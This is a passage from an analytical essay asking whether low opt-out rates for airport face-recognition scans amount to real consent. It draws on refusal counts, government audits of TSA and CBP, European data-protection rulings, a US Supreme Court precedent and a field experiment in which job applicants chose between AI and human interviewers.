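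The 2021 study also rules out actual time savings as an explanation for the low refusal rate. In 2020, DHS expected few refusals partly because the camera would save time, but the study found that boarding took slightly longer with face matching than without it. CBP thinks pandemic restrictions may have been responsible and expects the process to speed up. More than 99 percent of travelers still went along with face matching. They may have assumed it was faster, or they may not have cared.

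Citizens arriving by air refused about half as often as people at boarding gates. Face matching shortened the inspection on arrival, so they had more reason to accept it. To refuse, they also had to tell a CBP officer who was about to decide whether to let them through, while passengers at a gate usually had to tell an airline employee. Either difference could explain the gap, and the counts aren't enough to separate their effects.

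CBP projected that 61 million US citizens would arrive by air in 2024. If just 0.13 percent of them declined, about 80,000 people that year would have needed an officer who knew how to handle a refusal.

These counts also include only *recorded* refusals. They would probably miss the traveler in AJL's survey who said "I do not consent" and was scanned anyway, as well as a passenger who began to ask at the gate and gave up when the agent looked annoyed. CBP sends its airline and airport partners weekly performance reports, which it also uses to encourage them to use the system more. An airline that receives these reports has little reason to advertise the manual check or to worry that its staff record too few refusals.

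### From wanting to refuse to refusing

A traveler who does not want the scan becomes a recorded refusal only if several things go right. She must know that she can refuse and get the chance before the camera photographs her. Then she must bring herself to say so, and the officer must accept it. We can write this as a multiplication:

refusal rate = share who want to refuse × share of those who know they can × share of those who can ask in time × share of those who dare × share of those whose refusal the officer honors

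The scorecards that Buolamwini and colleagues collected from volunteers give rough values for the last four terms.

| Step | What the value counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Know they can refuse | Respondents who saw a sign | 0.445 |
| Can ask in time | Respondents who did not describe reaching the camera too soon | 0.805 |
| Dare to ask | Respondents who did not mention fear or discomfort | 0.883 |
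| Officer honors it | Requests to opt out that succeeded | 0.823 |

These four values multiply to 0.26, so if 10 percent of travelers wanted to refuse, TSA would record 2.6 percent as refusing. Conversely, a recorded rate of 0.18 percent would mean that about 0.7 percent of travelers had wanted to refuse, or about 0.3 percent if everyone had known they could refuse.

The model is useful mainly for showing where refusals can get lost. Its numbers are unreliable, and it does not fit even the survey they came from. The model predicts that if all 420 of AJL's respondents had wanted to refuse, 26 percent would have succeeded, but 46 percent actually did. Many of them had evidently learned about the option somewhere other than a sign, quite possibly from AJL's own campaign. About 77 percent seem to have known that they could refuse, and using that figure instead of the 44.5 percent who saw a sign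 raises the prediction to 45 percent, close to the actual result. For travelers who have never heard of AJL, the share who saw a sign is probably the better guess at how many know they can refuse, though still only a guess.

Multiplying the values also wrongly assumes that the steps are independent. Suppose 100 travelers want to refuse, 50 of them know that they can, and 50 would dare to. If knowing and daring are unrelated, 25 people will refuse. If the same 50 people know and dare, 50 will refuse. If none of the people who know would dare, nobody will. The first Las Vegas traveler in AJL's survey was nervous but had prepared, which suggests that knowledge and daring tend to go together. If so, the model underestimates how many people refuse.

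The estimate probably understates how many people want to refuse but don't dare to. The value of 0.883 comes from counting everyone who did not mention fear as unafraid, and people who volunteer for a campaign about face scans are likely to be bolder than average. In the phone-search experiments, only about one in four of those who presumably wanted to refuse did so, even after the experimenter had told them they could.

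The first two values need to change for the 2019 test because the agent asked travelers directly. If all of them knew they could refuse and had time to do so, the only remaining factors are whether they dared to refuse and how the officer responded.

| Assumptions | Share of objectors who succeed | Share who wanted to refuse, if 0.18% did |
|---|---|---|
| All four AJL values | 26% | 0.7% |
| Everyone knows | 59% | 0.3% |
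| Everyone knows and can ask in time | 73% | 0.25% |
| Everyone knows and can ask in time, but only one in four dares | 21% | 0.9% |

The last row allows for a good deal of social pressure, and it still puts the objectors at under 1 percent.

### What a rate near zero can show

That estimate is hard to reconcile with the polls. In 2025, Ipsos found that 16 percent of American adults opposed biometrics at TSA checkpoints. If the same share of travelers in the 2019 test wanted to refuse, only about one in 90 of them did. Pressure would have to be extraordinarily strong to produce that result. By the same arithmetic, about one in 25 likely objectors refused even among students who were asked to hand over their phones without being told they could refuse.

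A simpler explanation is that most people who oppose biometrics in a poll do not care enough to refuse a photograph when an agent gives them the choice. They may dislike the policy but think that one more picture of themselves does not matter.

This makes the 2019 count fairly strong evidence that few of those travelers were determined to avoid the camera. The evidence would be stronger if we knew that agents had asked everyone. DHS describes the procedure but does not report that anyone checked whether agents followed it. If agents had asked only one traveler in ten, and nobody else refused, the refusal rate among those asked would have been 1.8 percent.

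The count is much weaker evidence about travelers who had no settled view. The model leaves them out because it starts with people who already want to refuse. Some people in Johnson and Goldstein's experiment followed whichever default they were given. Travelers like them would accept the camera in an opt-out lane, but might well choose the officer if the checkpoint presented the two options equally. The agent still presented the camera as the default by asking travelers whether they wanted to opt out.

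If the agent asked each traveler and waited for an answer, the travelers were in much the same position as Simmons's board members. Their silence is good evidence of consent because of what the agent did, and it would be just as good if 5 percent had refused. A lane with a hidden sign and a silent officer might also record 0.18 percent, but we could learn almost nothing about consent from that figure. A rate that low could come from 1,000 travelers of whom two object and both refuse, or from 1,000 of whom 200 object and only two find out in time that they can refuse.

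Changing the procedure can help distinguish these cases. If officers in the second lane began to ask aloud and refusals rose from 2 to 50 per 1,000, at least some travelers had been using the camera because they didn't know they could refuse. The existing counts allow only a crude version of this comparison. People refused somewhat more often at boarding gates, where they had to raise the matter themselves, than in the TSA test, where the agent raised it. If ignorance were the main obstacle, we would expect the opposite. But the counts come from different years and involved different staff, and one was made during a pandemic, so the comparison is weak evidence.

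### What the person gets instead

Refusal rates also depend on the alternative. A traveler who declines TSA's full-body scanner, a separate machine that detects objects under clothing, gets a pat-down, which many people would find more intrusive. A low refusal rate would mainly show that travelers prefer the scanner to a pat-down. It would be poor evidence of whether they would choose either if they could avoid both.

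The consequence of declining the face scan is much milder, because the officer just looks at the license. This counts in TSA's favor, since few travelers can be accepting the camera to avoid something worse. At a boarding gate, an airline employee checks the passport of anyone who declines, as airlines did before they had cameras. A citizen who declines on arrival in the United States gives up a faster inspection, which early tests suggested would save about 15 seconds per person. Few people would consider that a serious penalty, although the delay can feel longer when others are waiting in line behind them.

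Touchless ID is opt-in, so TSA and the airlines can count the people who actively agreed to it. The number who have not joined is harder to interpret, because some people dislike the idea while others are not eligible or have never heard of the program. Low take-up would therefore not prove that travelers object to face matching, just as a low refusal rate at the CAT-2 does not prove that they approve of it.

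In principle, sign-ups under an opt-in rule could be combined with refusals under an opt-out rule. People who sign up probably want the scan, those who decline probably do not, and everyone else might go either way. An airport would have to offer the same scan to similar travelers under both rules. Touchless ID serves a narrower group of travelers and offers them extra convenience, so comparing its take-up with refusals at ordinary checkpoints would reflect those differences as well as the difference in consent rules.

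### When applicants chose their interviewer

The best recent data on a choice between AI and a person come from hiring. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) ran an experiment with about 70,000 applicants for real jobs. They randomly assigned some applicants to an interview with a human recruiter and others to one with an AI voice agent, and let a third group choose. In all three groups, human recruiters decided whom to hire based on the interview and a standardized test.

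ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025) describes a study of applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Poets&Quants for Execs' *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone* reports that 78 percent of the applicants who could choose picked the AI. The other 22 percent chose a person, more than 100 times the refusal rate in TSA's test.

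Much of the difference may come from how the recruiters offered the choice. Each applicant in this group had to pick either the AI or a human interviewer, with neither as the default, so nobody could end up with the AI by missing a sign. Applicants chose while arranging the interview, with no line of people waiting behind them. Both options led to the same recruiters and the same kind of decision.

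But the choice of interviewer also matters more. An interview can decide whether someone gets a job, and talking to a machine is very different from talking to a person. A face scan lasts a few seconds and replaces an equally brief look from an officer. More people would probably take the trouble to avoid an AI interviewer than an airport camera, even with identical instructions, so the experiment doesn't establish that 22 percent of travelers would choose the officer in an active-choice lane. It does show that a sizable minority can choose the human route when both are equally easy to pick, which no opt-out count could have shown.

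eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that convenience may explain some of the 78 percent, because applicants could book an AI interview sooner. Some of those who chose the AI may simply have wanted to get the interview over with. People can evidently prefer the AI overall while disliking parts of it. Applicants it interviewed found it significantly less natural than a person, and technical glitches disrupted about 7 percent of its interviews.

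Applicants also did not know that people the experiment assigned to the AI were 12 percent more likely to receive a job offer than those it assigned to a human. They could hardly have known, since professional recruiters had predicted otherwise. The result is an average for people who did not choose, and it may not hold for someone who does badly with machines. But an employer that offers the choice today could tell applicants about the result, so they would be better informed than applicants in the experiment were.

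Consent to AI note-taking in a clinic falls somewhere between the checkpoint and the job interview. The patient knows she has a choice because she is asked, and if she refuses, the doctor types the notes instead. But she needs the help and goodwill of the person asking, and she may think that refusing will make the doctor's day harder. If nearly every patient agreed, the uncertain term in the model would be the share who dare to refuse. For a national health database that includes everyone who does not opt out, the main uncertainty would be how many people know they can refuse, since they could object from home unobserved, but only if they had heard about the database and found the form.

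### When the choice itself gives something away

Even an active choice can count against someone if the organization draws conclusions from it. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes follow-up work in which Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi used data from the hiring experiment to model what happens when employers consider which interviewer an applicant picks. Applicants tend to choose the interviewer with whom they expect to look stronger, so employers can infer something about their abilities from the choice. Some of the 22 percent who wanted a human may therefore have had no objection to AI and just expected to make a better impression on a person.

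The effects depend on whether employers use an applicant's choice of interviewer and whether applicants know this. If employers ignore the choice, applicants benefit because they can pick the format that makes them look better. Employers then hire more people, including more who are poorly suited to the job. If employers use the choice without telling applicants, they hire more accurately, and weaker applicants are worse off. If both sides understand that the choice is informative, stronger applicants gain slightly, while weaker ones are still worse off than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random. These results come from a model and simulations, so they show what could happen, not what employers currently do.

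The middle case is the worst for consent, because the applicant thinks she is only choosing a format and nobody has told her that her choice also serves as evidence about her. She hasn't agreed to that use of her answer, even though she actively chose between two real options.

The same problem could arise at an airport if officers or software treated a refusal as a reason for suspicion. TSA's policy prohibits this. But where only two travelers in 1,000 decline, each one stands out, and it is reasonable for them to worry about looking suspicious. The rarer refusals are, the more this worry may discourage other travelers from refusing, which would keep refusals rare. An airport can measure how many people refuse by keeping a daily total for each lane, without recording who they were.

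## What audits found about notice, the option and the data

In the places they visit, auditors can check whether signs were posted where travelers could read them and what happened to travelers' photographs afterward. A count of refusals cannot show either. Three federal watchdogs have examined face scans at airports, starting with those CBP uses for international travelers.

### Border signs that went missing

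The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, visited three airports, a cruise port and a land crossing to see how CBP told travelers about its cameras. GAO's *Facial Recognition* (2020) describes some basic failures, though five sites cannot represent the whole country. At one boarding gate in Las Vegas, GAO staff found no privacy signs, although face matching had been running there for about two months. Local CBP officials had the signs in storage and put them up during the visit.

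Signs at two gates in the same airport contradicted each other. One said CBP would keep a US citizen's photo for up to 14 days, and the other said 12 hours, which was correct. CBP had shortened the period more than a year earlier, but officials said new signs were costly and they could not replace them all at once. The outdated sign did little damage to consent, since anyone who accepted 14 days had agreed to more than CBP was going to do. A sign that gave too short a period would have been a serious problem.

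The signs told travelers who wanted to refuse to ask a CBP officer or gate agent for "alternative procedures for identity verification", but didn't explain what those procedures were or whether asking for them would have consequences. CBP officers are seldom at boarding gates, so travelers might not find one to ask.

CBP officials thought more detail was unnecessary because opting out has no consequences, but a traveler who fears consequences needs to be told this. Members of privacy groups told GAO that when they or people they knew tried to opt out, officers and airline agents warned of extra security scrutiny, longer waits and even not being allowed to board. On Olsaretti's account, someone who gives in because she believes such a warning may not be choosing voluntarily, even if the warning is false.

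The signs went missing largely because nobody had the job of checking them. CBP required airlines to post them but did not enforce the rule. Its program office was too small to inspect the signs and relied on local officers, who told GAO they lacked the staff and had no instructions to check them. Airlines often share gates, and those that didn't use the cameras sometimes took the signs down. The next airline then had to remember to put them back.

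GAO's staff also checked what travelers could find out before a trip. CBP's online list of locations using face recognition omitted two Arizona crossings where trials had begun in 2018, and it was still incomplete in June 2020, a month after GAO had raised the problem. The staff called CBP's information line five times. Each time, either the line was not working or the operator did not know where CBP was using face recognition. These failures matter because travelers who learn about the option at home have the most time to decide.

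CBP later improved its notices. In January 2020, it began requiring airlines and other partners to place signs far enough in front of the camera for travelers to read them and opt out. This is close to Simmons's condition that a person must have a reasonable period to object. By 2022, GAO found that the notices were complete, although CBP was still working to make the signs consistently available.

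### TSA's early trials

GAO was more favorable about TSA, which was still only testing face matching. In Las Vegas in 2019, TSA attached a camera to its document reader for 30 days, a setup much like the later CAT-2. Staff asked PreCheck members whether they wanted to take part and gave them handouts. Signs marked the area as voluntary. Ten people volunteered in the roughly one hour that GAO watched. Everyone who took part also went through the ordinary identity check, so people who declined only skipped the face matching.

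Travelers in that trial gave much clearer consent than most travelers give today, but TSA kept their data for much longer. Its analysts had up to 180 days to delete the data, whereas a CAT-2 in routine use deletes the photograph within seconds.

An opt-out trial in Atlanta used CBP's gallery of photographs. GAO found signs in English and Spanish at the lane entrance and officials nearby to answer questions. Three travelers asked to opt out in about an hour, although local officials said the usual number was one or two a day.

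TSA's 2019 count, which produced the 0.18 percent refusal rate, probably also took place at the Atlanta checkpoint, because that was the only checkpoint trial on GAO's list using CBP's gallery that summer. The count works out to about 12 refusals a day, so the officials' impression was probably too low. DHS later wrote that the agent asked travelers whether they wanted to opt out, but officers in Atlanta told GAO that they typically scanned every adult who did not ask to opt out. If officers followed the same practice during the count, the low rate is weaker evidence of consent than DHS's description suggests.

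GAO concluded that the trials followed DHS's privacy principles, which call for clear notice and, as far as practicable, individual consent. It also said the trials were too small and short for a full assessment. Its approval therefore applies only to a few supervised lanes, one of which had an opt-in procedure that TSA has not kept at the standard checkpoint.

### Photographs on a contractor's network

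CBP also forbids airlines to keep the photographs and has the right to audit compliance. By May 2020, it had audited only one of more than 20 airline partners, though the program had verified the identities of more than 7 million travelers. Officials told GAO that audits had not been a priority because partners could not access CBP's databases and had no incentive to keep photographs for unauthorized purposes.

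Such rules had already failed at a subcontractor. During a test at the Anzalduas crossing in Texas, CBP photographed about 315,000 people in moving vehicles. An employee of the subcontractor copied face images onto a portable drive and loaded them onto the company's network, against CBP's rules. Someone then stole data from that network and posted it on the dark web. CBP told GAO that it had reviewed the posted data and found no evidence of images from Anzalduas.

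Three weeks after GAO published its report, the DHS inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, contradicted this. The inspector general found that CBP had failed to protect 184,000 images of travelers' faces, according to The Star's *Privacy of biometric data in US govt agency's hands in doubt* (2020). Images from the trial had reached the dark web, and Defense Daily's *DHS IG Blames CBP For Failing To Protect Biometric Data* attributes this to CBP's failure to use an encrypted device. CBP had a rule against copying the images, but someone with access to them copied them to a portable drive anyway.

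### A nationwide "pilot"

In its May 2025 staff report, PCLOB criticized TSA for still calling its nationwide rollout a "pilot." Travelers who hear that word are likely to expect something small and temporary. The label can also delay scrutiny, since GAO put off a full judgment in 2020 because the scans were only pilots.

PCLOB's staff found that TSA did not consistently follow its own rules on notice or its instructions to officers. They also found that officers could not switch off the camera on early devices. A traveler could object in time and have the officer accept her refusal, yet still be standing in front of a live camera. This may explain some of the cases in AJL's survey in which people were scanned after asking to opt out. Delta had already used a better design at the check-in kiosks GAO saw in Atlanta, where the camera stayed off until the traveler pressed a button to consent.

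Travelers who looked for the rules would have had trouble finding them. Federal agencies publish privacy impact assessments, which explain what personal data a system collects and how the agency protects it. But PCLOB found that TSA had no single assessment for the whole program, so readers had to piece the rules together from several documents. AJL's researchers had the same problem when they reached a page listing 48 assessments.

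EPIC's *PCLOB Staff Report Recommends TSA's Facial Recognition Program Remain Voluntary* (2025), a summary by a privacy advocacy group, reports that the DHS chief privacy officer had not reviewed whether TSA was complying with privacy rules. Directive 026-11, the 2023 DHS policy that gave citizens a right to opt out, required that review. TSA had not disclosed a schedule for such reviews or committed to sharing the results with oversight bodies.

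PCLOB's staff did not survey signs across airports, so "inconsistent" could mean that a few lanes lacked a sign or that many did. AJL's survey cannot show which, because its respondents were volunteers.

Many of PCLOB's findings favored TSA. It found that the software was highly accurate, the devices deleted photographs quickly, and one-to-one matching posed limited privacy risks. Privacy groups had told GAO in 2020 that one-to-one matching protected travelers better than matching against a gallery. On accuracy, however, the BL:UF's *TSA's Face Scan Is Optional* (2026) reports that TSA's own tests found a gap in match rates for Black travelers. At a CAT-2, a traveler whom the software fails to match gets a manual check, just like one who declines.

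The evidence from May 2025 supported TSA's promise to delete photographs better than its promise to notify travelers. The signs were accurate about what happened to a traveler's photograph, but TSA could not be sure that she had seen one.

### Who else could copy the images

The next audit complicated that favorable finding about data. In November 2024, a bipartisan group of senators asked the DHS inspector general to examine TSA's face scans, including TSA's legal authority for them and their effect on privacy. The inspector general's office replied to one of the senators by pointing to an audit of TSA's identity checks that it had announced on January 21, 2025 (DHS OIG, 2025).

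The inspector general published only a summary of the results, as report OIG-26-27, in September 2026. The detailed findings are classified, as Cope and Ladun (2026) explain in *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial Recognition Data*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. In *Four Audits, One Camera, and the Grade TSA Won't Show You* (2026), Bureaucracy Times describes the summary as broadly favorable to the program and complains that the part said to support this conclusion is secret. Secrecy can be justified, since details of how well the cameras catch impostors would help impostors, but it means travelers have to take the favorable conclusion on trust.

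The summary also reported a "significant weakness" in how the technology protects passengers' privacy. During repairs, a contractor could copy images of passports and driver's licenses, and TSA could not confirm that anyone had erased the copies. *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access* (Kimery, 2026) adds that the vendor could extract these images without TSA's knowledge. The auditors found that TSA promptly deleted routine passenger photographs, according to *TSA Facial Recognition Technology* (CaraComp, 2026), an article from a company that sells face recognition.

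A vendor's ability to take images does not prove that it misused any. The images at issue also came from identity documents, not the checkpoint camera. But a stolen copy of a license could do more harm than an unlabeled snapshot, because a license usually shows a name, an address and a date of birth along with the face.

The finding matters for consent because the promise about data is part of what a traveler agrees to. Most adults in the 2025 Ipsos poll found biometrics acceptable as long as the government deletes the pictures afterward, so for them, failing to delete the pictures would invalidate the agreement.

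On the evidence of this audit, TSA kept its promise about the live photograph, but its public assurances went further. In July 2026, less than two months before news of the audit, TSA said that a traveler's verification and information are gone once she clears the checkpoint, according to ABC13 Houston's *TSA says it doesn't store traveler information after security ID checks* (2026). If a contractor could copy license images without TSA finding out, the agency was in no position to give that assurance about all of a traveler's information, even if no contractor had copied any.

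Refusing the scan would not have helped much either. Cope and Ladun worry about the millions of passengers who do not opt out, but a CAT-2 also reads the license of a traveler who declines. Unless the machine handles her document differently, a contractor could have copied her license image as easily as anyone else's. Because the weakness involves a document every traveler has to hand over, it matters to the optional scan mainly as evidence of how closely TSA supervises the people with access to its machines.

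TSA also controls some exceptions to deletion. Officials said that TSA can change the system to log data for testing, according to Nextgov's *TSA's facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025). TSA posts signs when it does this. A traveler who sees the sign can still give valid consent to the longer retention, but one who relies on what she read at home has agreed to different terms. The quality of the notice is hard to separate from the truth of the promise, because the promise changes and travelers learn of the change from a sign.

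A different audit, published around the beginning of October 2026, covered TSA's computer systems more generally. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *TSA's weak IT access controls increased likelihood of 'catastrophic damage,' watchdog finds* that the inspector general found vulnerabilities that could let an attacker compromise networks and reach sensitive information. This is less direct evidence about face scans. An intruder on a network would find few checkpoint photographs if the devices delete them within seconds, so prompt deletion protects travelers even where other security is poor.

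### Whether the option could be withdrawn

Even an option that works well today may not last. Travelers can decline the scan because DHS and TSA policy lets them, and a policy is easier to change than a law. Bills in Congress to pause the program date back to 2023, but none had passed by late August 2026, according to The BL:UF.

The DHS part of that policy has been in doubt since February 2025, when the department took Directive 026-11 off its website. If the directive has lapsed, citizens now rely only on TSA's own policy, as non-citizens at the checkpoint already did.

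Pekoske predicted that biometrics would become compulsory, but TSA said in February 2025 that it had no current plans to require them. That statement does not bind a later administrator. The scan was still optional at the end of November 2026.

TSA officials told GAO that a 2001 aviation security law authorizes them to verify identities with face recognition at airports, although privacy groups questioned whether this authority covers domestic travelers. Openly making the camera compulsory would at least be honest, because TSA would have to defend that authority in public and could no longer describe travelers as having agreed.

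Declining could also become harder even if TSA's policy keeps the scan voluntary. Automatic gates move the officer away from the place where travelers are supposed to say they decline. Manual checks can already be slow where officers lack the equipment, as one traveler in AJL's survey found in San Francisco. If airports move staff and equipment away from manual checks because few people ask for them, declining will become slower, and fewer people will decline.

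A traveler who understands the choice today and accepts the camera still consents, even if the option is later withdrawn. In Simmons's example, the board members have agreed to meet on Tuesday even if the chairman stops asking for objections next month. But uncertainty about the option's future can affect people who would rather refuse. Some of AJL's respondents said officers had told them that the scan would soon be mandatory, and a traveler who believes this may see little point in holding up the line to avoid one photograph. Low refusal rates make the option easy for TSA to keep because few travelers need the manual check, but they also mean that few would notice if it disappeared.

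## How regulators and courts have judged consent to face scans

Under European data protection law, a traveler who walks past a sign and says nothing has not consented to a face scan. American judges are more willing to treat going along with a scan as consent, but in airport cases they may never have to decide whether a traveler consented, because the government can usually justify security screening without consent. Many of the best-known rulings on face scans were also decided on other grounds, such as where an airport stored the data.

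### The European test

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data in the European Union since 2018, and the United Kingdom kept a nearly identical version after leaving. Article 4(11) defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Under the recitals, which explain the regulation's articles, silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity do not count as consent. The board members in Simmons's example, who agreed to a Tuesday meeting by keeping quiet, would not have consented under this definition.

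Article 7 of the GDPR requires an organization to be able to prove that a person consented, and to make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. Article 9 forbids organizations to use biometric data to identify someone unless an exception applies, and the consent exception requires explicit consent. Recital 43 casts doubt on consent wherever there is a clear imbalance between the person and the organization, particularly if the organization is a public authority.

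Besides consent, the legal grounds on which an organization may use personal data include a legal duty and the performance of a contract, so it can win a case about face scans without having asked anyone for consent. Whichever ground it chooses, the organization may not collect more data than it needs, so it can lose a case even if everyone agreed to the scans.

### Silence in a canteen and at an airport gate

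Chelmer Valley High School in Essex, which has about 1,200 pupils aged 11 to 18, began taking canteen payments by face recognition in March 2023. It sent parents a slip to return if they did not want their child to take part, and assumed that everyone else agreed. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, reprimanded the school and explained that the law does not accept an opt-out as valid consent (*Essex school reprimanded after using facial recognition technology for canteen payments*, 2024). Most of the pupils were also old enough to decide for themselves, so the school should have asked them rather than their parents. It later asked the pupils to opt in.

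The ICO's *Reprimand* (2024) lists only one infringement, the school's failure to carry out the risk assessment that Article 35(1) requires before it started. The ICO discussed the invalid consent in its reasons but did not reprimand the school for it. It focused on the missing assessment because a proper one would have caught the other mistakes. Its view of opt-outs still follows directly from the wording of Article 4, so there is little reason to doubt it.

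In September 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, suspended a face-scanning system at Milan's Linate airport because there were too few safeguards to keep it from being used on passengers who had not signed up, according to Reuters' *Italy privacy watchdog halts facial recognition at Milan airport* (2025). The airport had introduced the system, FaceBoarding, in May 2024 to let passengers use face scans to pass through security and boarding gates. Passengers signed up at a kiosk or in an app, and the operator, SEA Milan Airports, described the service as available "on a voluntary basis only".

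The final ruling, the Garante's *Provvedimento del 12 marzo 2026* (2026), explains how this happened. Three of the 12 gates into the security area accepted FaceBoarding, but passengers who had not enrolled could use them too. The system compared each face with a central database, so it had to scan everyone who came to these gates to tell who was enrolled. SEA replied that signs clearly marked the gates and warned of possible biometric processing, and that the system deleted unenrolled passengers' templates in less than 1.5 seconds.

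The Garante held that neither point mattered. The system had made biometric templates of people who had never consented, and SEA had no other legal ground for doing so. Quick deletion, which is also one of the best features of TSA's CAT-2, did not make up for the missing consent. The decision is the closest European precedent for an American checkpoint where a sign is posted and the officer says nothing.

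The Garante also made findings about the Linate passengers who had signed up. SEA kept their templates in a central database under its own control, left them unencrypted until September 2025, and could hold them for up to 12 months. Its privacy notice wrongly told app users that the template stayed only on their phones. The Garante treated the false notice as a breach of the duty to inform people, and did not say whether it also invalidated their consent. The false notice seems a good reason to doubt the consent of anyone who signed up because they believed their template would never leave their phone.

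SEA reported that 24,550 of about 3.3 million passengers on the routes concerned, or 0.75 percent, had enrolled in FaceBoarding. In TSA's 2019 test, where travelers were scanned unless they opted out, more than 99 percent accepted the scan. The two figures are not directly comparable, since joining FaceBoarding took some effort and only a few gates accepted it. But an operator that counted everyone who walked through a signposted gate as willing would have reported much more support than one that counted only people who signed up.

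### When people say yes to someone they depend on

A school in Skellefteå, in northern Sweden, was much more careful than the one in Essex. For three weeks, a camera filmed 22 pupils as they entered a classroom, and software compared them with photographs taken in advance to record who was present. Their guardians had received information about the project and given explicit permission. Pupils could choose to have their attendance recorded in the usual way, and those who took part could withdraw at any time.

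Sweden's data protection authority, Datainspektionen, ruled that consent to face scans for school attendance was invalid, and fined the local school board 200,000 kronor. In *Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (2019), it reasoned that pupils depend on their school for grades, student aid and their chances of further study or work. It added that schools must record attendance and that the record matters a good deal to the pupil. It contrasted this with taking pictures for a school directory, which a government inquiry had thought a school might base on consent. The authority also found that the scans were more intrusive than taking attendance required and that the board had not assessed the risks properly.

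The board appealed and lost. Stockholm's Administrative Court of Appeal agreed that the consent could not be considered voluntary, according to MLex's *Facial recognition usage by Swedish school* (2021). This case is stronger authority on consent than the one in Essex because a regulator and a court both ruled directly on it.

Some readers will find the result too strict, since ordinary attendance-taking was an acceptable alternative by Olsaretti's standard and Datainspektionen did not find that anyone had pressured a pupil or a parent. It inferred the lack of freedom from their relationship with the school. The phone-search experiments offer some support for this approach, since a regulator who reads a file months later could easily underestimate the pressure. But the approach also denies the system to families who truly wanted it.

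A European regulator could raise the same doubt about an agency like TSA, a public authority, even if its officers asked every traveler aloud. The doubt should be weaker, though, because a traveler does not depend on the officer for years, as a pupil depends on a school. Datainspektionen also pointed out that the GDPR makes no exception for pilot projects, so calling a nationwide program a "pilot", as TSA did, would not have exempted it.

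Workers at Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centers in the UK, had even less freedom to refuse. The ICO (2024) ordered the company to stop scanning employees' faces and fingerprints to record their hours. Serco said it would consider an alternative for anyone who objected, but it warned staff in its written procedure that refusing to enroll could lead to disciplinary action. When one employee complained, Serco offered a meeting with the software supplier and said the employee would have to use the system on returning to work.

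Serco never claimed that its workers had consented, so the case is not strictly a ruling on consent. According to the ICO's *Enforcement Notice* (2024), Serco argued that the scans were necessary for its employment contracts and its legitimate business interests. The ICO rejected both arguments because cards, fobs or sign-in sheets could record workers' hours, and Serco had produced no evidence of widespread cheating with them. When the ICO considered whether the scans were fair, it took the imbalance of power into account and said that even workers who knew they could object might not have felt able to.

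The notice also shows that complaints can reveal little. Serco had scanned 2,283 workers about 7 million times, yet the company and the ICO had each received only one complaint. The investigation began because an ICO employee happened to see the scanner at a leisure center.

### Where agreement does not settle the matter

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, has considered airports in more detail. France's regulator asked it how airports and airlines may store the face templates of passengers who use face recognition to get through the airport faster. The EDPB's *Opinion 11/2024 on the use of facial recognition* (2024) says explicitly that the Board did not examine whether passengers' consent would be valid. Its conclusions concern storage and security. SEA was right to call the opinion non-binding.

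The EDPB approved two arrangements in principle, provided that the operator adds safeguards and shows that nothing less intrusive would work as well. In one, the template stays on the passenger's own device. In the other, the airport stores it in encrypted form and only the passenger holds the key. Both compare the passenger only with her own template. The Board rejected two arrangements in which the airport or the airline holds the keys to a central database and searches it to identify each passenger. Explicit consent would not make these acceptable, because the use of the data must still be necessary and proportionate.

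TSA's two programs would each have a different problem under these rules. The CAT-2's one-to-one comparison resembles what the Board approved, but TSA does not obtain explicit consent for it. Touchless ID obtains consent but searches a central gallery controlled by the government. The opinion covers only airport operators and airlines, not border control, so it would not determine whether a government program is legal, even in Europe.

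Although the Board did not rule on consent, it described what valid consent at an airport would require. Passengers would have to agree explicitly and be able to withdraw easily. Those who declined should not face significantly longer delays, and nobody should receive extra advantages for accepting. Read strictly, the last condition would be hard to meet for any program whose main attraction is a shorter line. The Board suggested separate, clearly marked lanes so that cameras do not scan people who have not agreed. It also mentioned social pressure and advised against designs in which one passenger's refusal holds up the others, as happened when the Las Vegas traveler declined and the officer closed her lane.

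The Spanish data protection agency fined the airport operator Aena €10,043,002 in November 2025 for breaching Article 35 by introducing face recognition without a valid assessment of the risks, according to Majorca Daily Bulletin's *Data Protection Agency fines Spain airport authority €10 million* (2025). This was not a ruling on consent, though it is easily mistaken for one. The agency found that less intrusive methods were available and ordered Aena to stop processing biometric data until it had completed a proper assessment, as Spain in English (2025) reported.

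Aena stressed that passengers had consented, according to Andalucia Today's *Spanish airport authority fined €10 million for using facial recognition scanners* (2025). They may well have, but that does not refute the charge, because a passenger who agrees to a system can reasonably expect the operator to have checked its risks beforehand. Aena (2025) called the breach a formal one and said it would challenge the fine in court.

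In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a new exception to Article 9 of the GDPR that could make consent less important for some of these systems. It would cover confirming a person's identity when the biometric data, or the means of checking it, remain under that person's sole control. An airport using a template on a passenger's own phone might then not need her explicit consent under Article 9. The exception would not have helped SEA, which held the templates itself, and the proposal did not change the definition of consent.

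### American courts and the right to say no

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. A search with valid consent is reasonable, and the leading case on what makes consent valid is *Schneckloth v. Bustamonte* (1973). A police officer in California stopped a car with a burned-out headlight and asked one of the passengers whether he could search it. The passenger, who had not been told that he could refuse, answered, "Sure, go ahead," and the police found stolen checks under a seat.

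The Supreme Court held that consent must be voluntary, and that judges should decide this by looking at all the circumstances, including the person's age and education, how the police behaved, and whether the person knew they could refuse. The government does not have to prove that the person knew. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented because he could not see how a decision made without knowing the alternative could count as a choice. Most of the philosophers discussed earlier would agree with him.

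The *Schneckloth* majority's main practical objection to requiring a warning was that police ask to search in informal, quickly changing situations. The decision does not require TSA officers to give a warning either, but that objection carries much less weight at a checkpoint, where officers make the same request at the same podium all day and could easily add one sentence to a fixed procedure.

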